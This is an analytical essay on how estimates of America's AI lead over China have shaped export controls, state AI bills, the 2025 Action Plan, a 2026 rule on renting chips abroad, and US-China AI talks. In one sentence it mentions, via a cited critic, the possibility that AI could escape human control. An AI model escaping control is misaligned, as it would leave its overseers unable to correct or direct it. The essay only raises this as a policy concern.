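In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Fear of losing a race to AGI was part of the reason, according to Transformer. Three weeks earlier, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible". No estimate of the lead could count against that aim, because a large lead could still be extended and a small one made extending it more urgent.

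Some of the people behind the controls also had the corrected figures. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces key work on the controls to officials who had overlapped at CSET, including Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. CSET had already reported that Chinese government spending was far below the rumoured $70 billion and that American companies led in private investment. These officials were well placed to know that America was ahead, and they still favoured controls.

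Better evidence about which chip specifications matter for training would have changed the export controls far more than a better count of Chinese start-ups. The rule identified restricted chips by their arithmetic performance and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections, left arithmetic performance roughly unchanged, and sold the new versions to China as the A800 and H800. The government closed this gap a year later. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that Chinese customers had by then bought A800s and H800s equivalent to about 155,000 H100s, about two and a half times what they had bought legally in the two years before the controls. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, less than 2 per cent of those sold.

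### A slogan against SB 1047

The 2024 campaign against California's SB 1047 warned that safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". That would have been true only if the tests delayed American developers by more than their lead over Chinese ones. The delay and the lead can both be measured in months, but the slogan gave no figure for either. On Epoch AI's index, the lead has averaged seven months since 2023. If testing had added a month to each release, American companies would still have been about six months ahead, assuming Chinese companies kept to the same pace.

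A figure like that would have weakened the slogan, but it might not have saved the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how risky their uses were. His veto message also said that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, a headline statistic that either side could have used. A state with that much of the industry has a lot to lose if companies leave, but also unusual power to set rules that they will accept.

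### Sacks and DeepSeek

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", later said that R1 showed how competitive the race was and that Trump had been right to rescind an order that "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

R1 can't have been the reason for the repeal, which the Republican platform had promised in July 2024. Sacks's argument for the repeal was that the American lead was small and that the order had slowed American companies. The first claim was at least partly right, although unreleased models and the misread $5.6 million made the lead look smaller than it was. Neither R1 nor its cost is evidence that the order slowed American companies. It had been in force for almost fifteen months, during which OpenAI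 released o1 and announced o3. Records of how much staff time the order took up, or how long it delayed releases, would have tested that claim.

Dario Amodei drew a different conclusion from the same model. His essay that month, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that R1 made limits on chip exports more important. He thought companies would spend any savings from cheaper training on larger models, so the number of chips would still decide who stayed ahead. DeepSeek could buy H800s legally because of how the 2022 rule was written, which opponents of the controls would overlook if they cited R1 as proof that the controls had failed.

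### The Action Plan of July 2025

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It proposes to remove regulatory barriers, build data centres faster, discourage state AI laws and buy more AI for the government. These proposals don't depend on who is ahead. Two cabinet secretaries have supported the same policy while describing the race in seemingly different ways. In clips that Brookings played on a podcast in 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was "trailing substantially" and that America wanted to keep its lead, while Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

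For the part about infrastructure, a good figure would have helped: the number of American chips standing idle for lack of electricity.

The opening line may have done some harm. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant told one meeting that the line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but better figures could not have prevented the harm it describes, because the line contains no figures.

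### Chips for rent

Until November 2026 a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in a data centre abroad. That month the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Exporters also need a licence to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is an American company.

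In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule was needed to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions. The announcement didn't estimate how much computing power those companies were renting, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) points out. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, had put the amount at about 1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, with a range from 680,000 to 1.46 million.

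The rule's limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 of them, little more than a third of the number DeepSeek used for V3. The limit applies to a single data centre or a linked group, so it isn't directly comparable with a national total. Still, even the lowest estimate of that total, 680,000, is about 900 times the limit, so anyone who thought renting was a problem at 1.46 million would also have thought so at the lower figure.

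The timing had more to do with events than with figures. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials began to map the rentals after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) links the rule to a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although BIS normally writes its own rules.

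Ten months earlier, the same administration had moved the other way. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a January 2026 rule that replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200. Estimates throughout the year showed that China was short of chips, so the evidence had changed less than who controlled the policy.

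### How much lead does each argument need?

| Position | If the American lead is large | If it is small |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caution while there is time | Test models thoroughly | Seek an agreement with China first |
| Speed above all | Don't give the lead away | There is no time for caution |
| Controls that buy time for safety (Amodei) | Protect the lead | Tighten controls to rebuild it |
| Diffusion before invention (Ding) | Spread AI through the economy | Spread AI through the economy |
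| Shared risks (Sheehan and Cuéllar) | Prepare for them together | Prepare for them together |

Only people in the first row would change course much if someone corrected the figure, and their position also depends on more than the size of the lead. At a 2026 hearing reported in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute said that people had generally considered Chinese models about seven months behind. How much a pause for safety work would shorten that lead depends on whether Chinese developers rely on American models. If they advance independently, a three-month American pause would cut the lead to four months. If they rely partly on American models, they would slow down too, and the lead would shrink by less.

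Chinese laboratories do depend on American ones to some extent, for example through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Chan told Congress that Chinese distillation of American models was serious but could improve a model only so far, and that Chinese laboratories were also producing real innovations. None of the estimates of the gap measures how fast Chinese laboratories would advance if American ones slowed down, which is the number a cautious government would most want.

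Advocates of faster AI development usually argue that the lead is small, but a large lead rarely changes their minds. When Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development in September 2026, Leavy (2026) objected in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that Beijing would benefit. Critics can raise this objection whatever the size of the lead, because they can always say that the leader is giving something away.

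Amodei supports both slower AI development and export controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Rhodium Group connects this to export controls, explaining that America can slow down only if China does too. Chhabra (2025), the former CSET researcher, made Anthropic's case for controls to a Senate committee, calling access to chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

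Anthropic has used at least one weak statistic. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark told Congress that America's share of world semiconductor production had fallen from 40 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent, and warned that something similar might happen to AI infrastructure without strong controls (Clark, 2025). But the figure includes chips for cars and washing machines, and it counts factories by location, although Nvidia designs its chips in California and has most of them made in Taiwan. The figure supports building factories more than it supports restricting exports, and leaving it out would not weaken the case for controls.

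That case also requires controls to lengthen the lead, which analysts can try to estimate, and somebody to spend the extra time on safety. The number of chips does not guarantee the second, because a company that is six months ahead may use the time to extend its lead to nine. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, adds that Amodei never establishes which capabilities the lead should be in, how large it should be or how long it should last. Bauschard also asks why, if AI could escape human control as Amodei warns, anyone should assume that America would control what it had built first.

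Jeffrey Ding, who described the "AI abstraction problem", thinks invention is the wrong thing to measure. In his history of earlier industrial revolutions, Germany led in chemicals before the First World War and Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but the United States did better in both periods because it spread machine tools, and later computers, through many more industries, helped by a broad supply of ordinary engineers. Ding also sorted the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, an annual ranking of countries, into measures of innovation and measures of diffusion. China's average rank was about 14th on the innovation indicators and 47th on the diffusion indicators.

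If Ding is right, a gap of a few months between the best models matters little, because a technology of this kind takes decades to spread. A month of safety testing would then do almost no competitive harm, whoever was ahead. But Ding's ranking is from before ChatGPT, and its indicators describe technology in general. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the monthly users of ByteDance's chatbot Doubao at 345 million, about a quarter of China's population. Consumers have adopted it quickly, but the figure doesn't show whether factories and hospitals have changed how they work.

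Ding and Amodei disagree mainly about speed. Rhodium Group sees the central issue as "recursive self-improvement", the use of AI to build better AI. If models can soon design their successors without human help, a lead of a few months might grow until no rival could catch up, and diffusion would come too late to matter. If the effects arrive gradually, Ding's history is a better guide. Past counts of models or patents can't show which view is right.

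Officials in Washington often ask Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment who is winning. They reject the question, and Transformer quotes their answer that "Artificial intelligence is winning, and we're nowhere near ready". A model that helps someone make a biological weapon is dangerous to both the United States and China, wherever it comes from. This position holds whatever the figures show, but a government that accepts it still has to decide what to do if the other won't cooperate, and the size of the lead matters to that decision.

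### One forecast, two policies

People can draw opposite conclusions from the same numbers in Rhodium Group's forecast. The forecast compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent, and estimates the ratio in 2030 under two American policies.

| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
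| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals with China, with rentals through American cloud companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement of controls | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

A supporter of controls will read down the columns, where strict enforcement improves the American position in both and more than triples the ratio if Chinese production grows slowly. Jensen Huang and others argue that controls themselves push China to make its own chips. If they are right, the fair comparison is between deals with slow Chinese growth and enforcement with quick growth. The ratio would be 5 to 1 in both cases, so America would have given up the sales without improving its position.

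Both readings are arithmetically correct. They rest on different assumptions about how much Chinese chip production responds to American policy, and a more precise ratio wouldn't help show which assumption is right.

Evidence on Huawei's factories might have changed policy. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and calculated that this would still give it only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power. That share would fall to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, even if Huawei made two million chips and then four million. CFR concluded that export controls should stay. The figures weaken the claim that controls are making China self-sufficient, at least so far. But someone who wants to sell chips to China could use the same 2 per cent to argue that America is too far ahead for a few sales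 to matter.

### Where a number had to go

Exaggerated figures for Chinese spending could easily influence budgets, because a budget has to specify an amount. The NSCAI's call for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending would have been harder to defend if members of Congress had believed that the American and Chinese governments were spending similar amounts. It is impossible to say how much smaller the budgets would have been, since the Pentagon had its own reasons for wanting AI.

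Headline figures probably also affect how urgently policymakers act. Kimi K3 prompted the review of rented chips in August 2026, and a high score for a Chinese model is easier to act on than a warning about a loophole experts have known about for years. Better data on rentals might have led to the rule sooner.

Evidence probably had the most influence on what officials chose to restrict. They restricted chips rather than conference papers or student exchanges because China depended on foreign suppliers for chips. They also selected five countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", in the rule's words (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*), which implies some judgment about where chips were going. Values and fear of the worst case decided the larger questions of whether America should seek dominance or a modest lead, and whether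 a small chance of falling behind justified less caution about the technology itself.

### What better reporting would look like

ChinaTalk's estimate of China's computing power is a good model, partly because it shows how uncertain it is. It puts the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent confidence that the true figure is between 1.8 million and 4.8 million, and breaks it down by source.

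| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The table lets readers choose the definition that suits their question. Leaving out rented chips cuts the total to about 1.8 million and China's share of the world's supply from 14 per cent to 9. The smaller total is the right one for estimating what China could still use if every foreign data centre cut it off, while the larger is better for estimating what its companies can train today. A headline that gives either figure without its definition will mislead some readers.

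Reporting ranges also prevents false disagreements. The central estimate for smuggled chips in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's. The two figures seem to conflict when reported without their ranges, but the ranges mostly overlap.

ChinaTalk also explained that it raised its estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors described a plot involving executives of the server maker Supermicro. A reader who knows this won't mistake the extra 72,000 for a surge in smuggling. ChinaTalk's separate demand-side analysis worked backwards from how much computing China's AI companies seem to need and also arrived at 2.8 million. Its author admits to a lot of guessing, so the close match is probably partly luck.

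Units need the same care. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If those were all H100s, which draw about 1.4 kilowatts each including servers and cooling, there would be roughly a million. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so the total in H100-equivalents could be much higher. Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. They put it at 24 gigawatts, against 56 for the United States. The ratio is only 2.3 to 1 because these figures include data centres that do no AI work.

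The most useful change would be to start from the decision and work back to the measure:

- For a chip control, how many months does it add before Chinese developers can match a given American model?
- For a safety-testing law, how many days do the tests delay a release, and how often do they find something dangerous?
- For a plan to spread American technology, what share of foreign businesses use American models for real work?

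The last of these differs from a count of exported chips. Bresnick (2026) observes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the same American hardware and cloud services also help Chinese models spread. A data centre full of Nvidia chips that runs the Chinese model Kimi all day would count as a success by the number of chips exported, but as a failure by the last measure.

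Some of the missing data exists but has not been published. ChinaTalk asked the four main American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would answer. It wants the government to make cloud providers identify their customers. The November rule is a small step towards this, as it requires monthly reports on chips sent to American companies in the five named countries. If BIS published the totals, outsiders could replace some of their guesses with data.

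Even good reporting lets people quote whichever end of a range they like. Someone who wants tighter controls can say that China may have 4.8 million H100-equivalents, and an opponent can say that it may have only 1.8 million. The Air Force did much the same with estimates of Soviet missiles. Publishing the central estimate beside the range helps, but a government that plans for the worst case will still plan around the upper end, however carefully an analyst labels it.

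### What no count can supply

A complete list of China's chips wouldn't show what its leaders intend to do with them. The same cluster can train a model for hospitals or one for the army, and the leaders may not have decided which yet. Documents such as the AI+ Initiative are better evidence of intentions than any figure, although governments can change their plans or hide them.

Unreleased systems are a second blind spot. American officials can find out about those at American laboratories by asking, but they need spies or an agreement to exchange information to find out about those at Chinese laboratories.

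### Talks and bills in late 2026

The two governments have taken a first step towards such an agreement. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's new name for AI of every kind. Mentions of superintelligence in American documents will therefore rise steeply, and much of the increase will come from the new definition.

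The next round of talks was due in November. Bessent wanted each country to be able to alert the other quickly if something went seriously wrong with one of its models. But by the middle of the month, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had explained publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel needs a definition of an incident more than an estimate of anyone's lead. An alert would also reveal something about what a laboratory's unreleased models can do, and such knowledge makes some of the modelled races safer and others more dangerous.

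The contest over chips continued despite the talks. BIS issued its rule on rentals days before Trump left to meet Xi again in Shenzhen. Congress is considering further limits, including the Remote Access Security Act. EconoTimes reports that another chip bill, the AI Overwatch Act, has reached the negotiations over the annual defence package.

Congress also has three major proposals to regulate the most capable models, though Transformer reported that none had become law by early December. Each would set up official evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Amodei had set out his own principles for legislation a few weeks earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Unlike most of the earlier decisions, a limit on capability growth would depend a good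 deal on whether Chinese models were three months behind or ten, because officials would have to decide how much to slow development and for how long.
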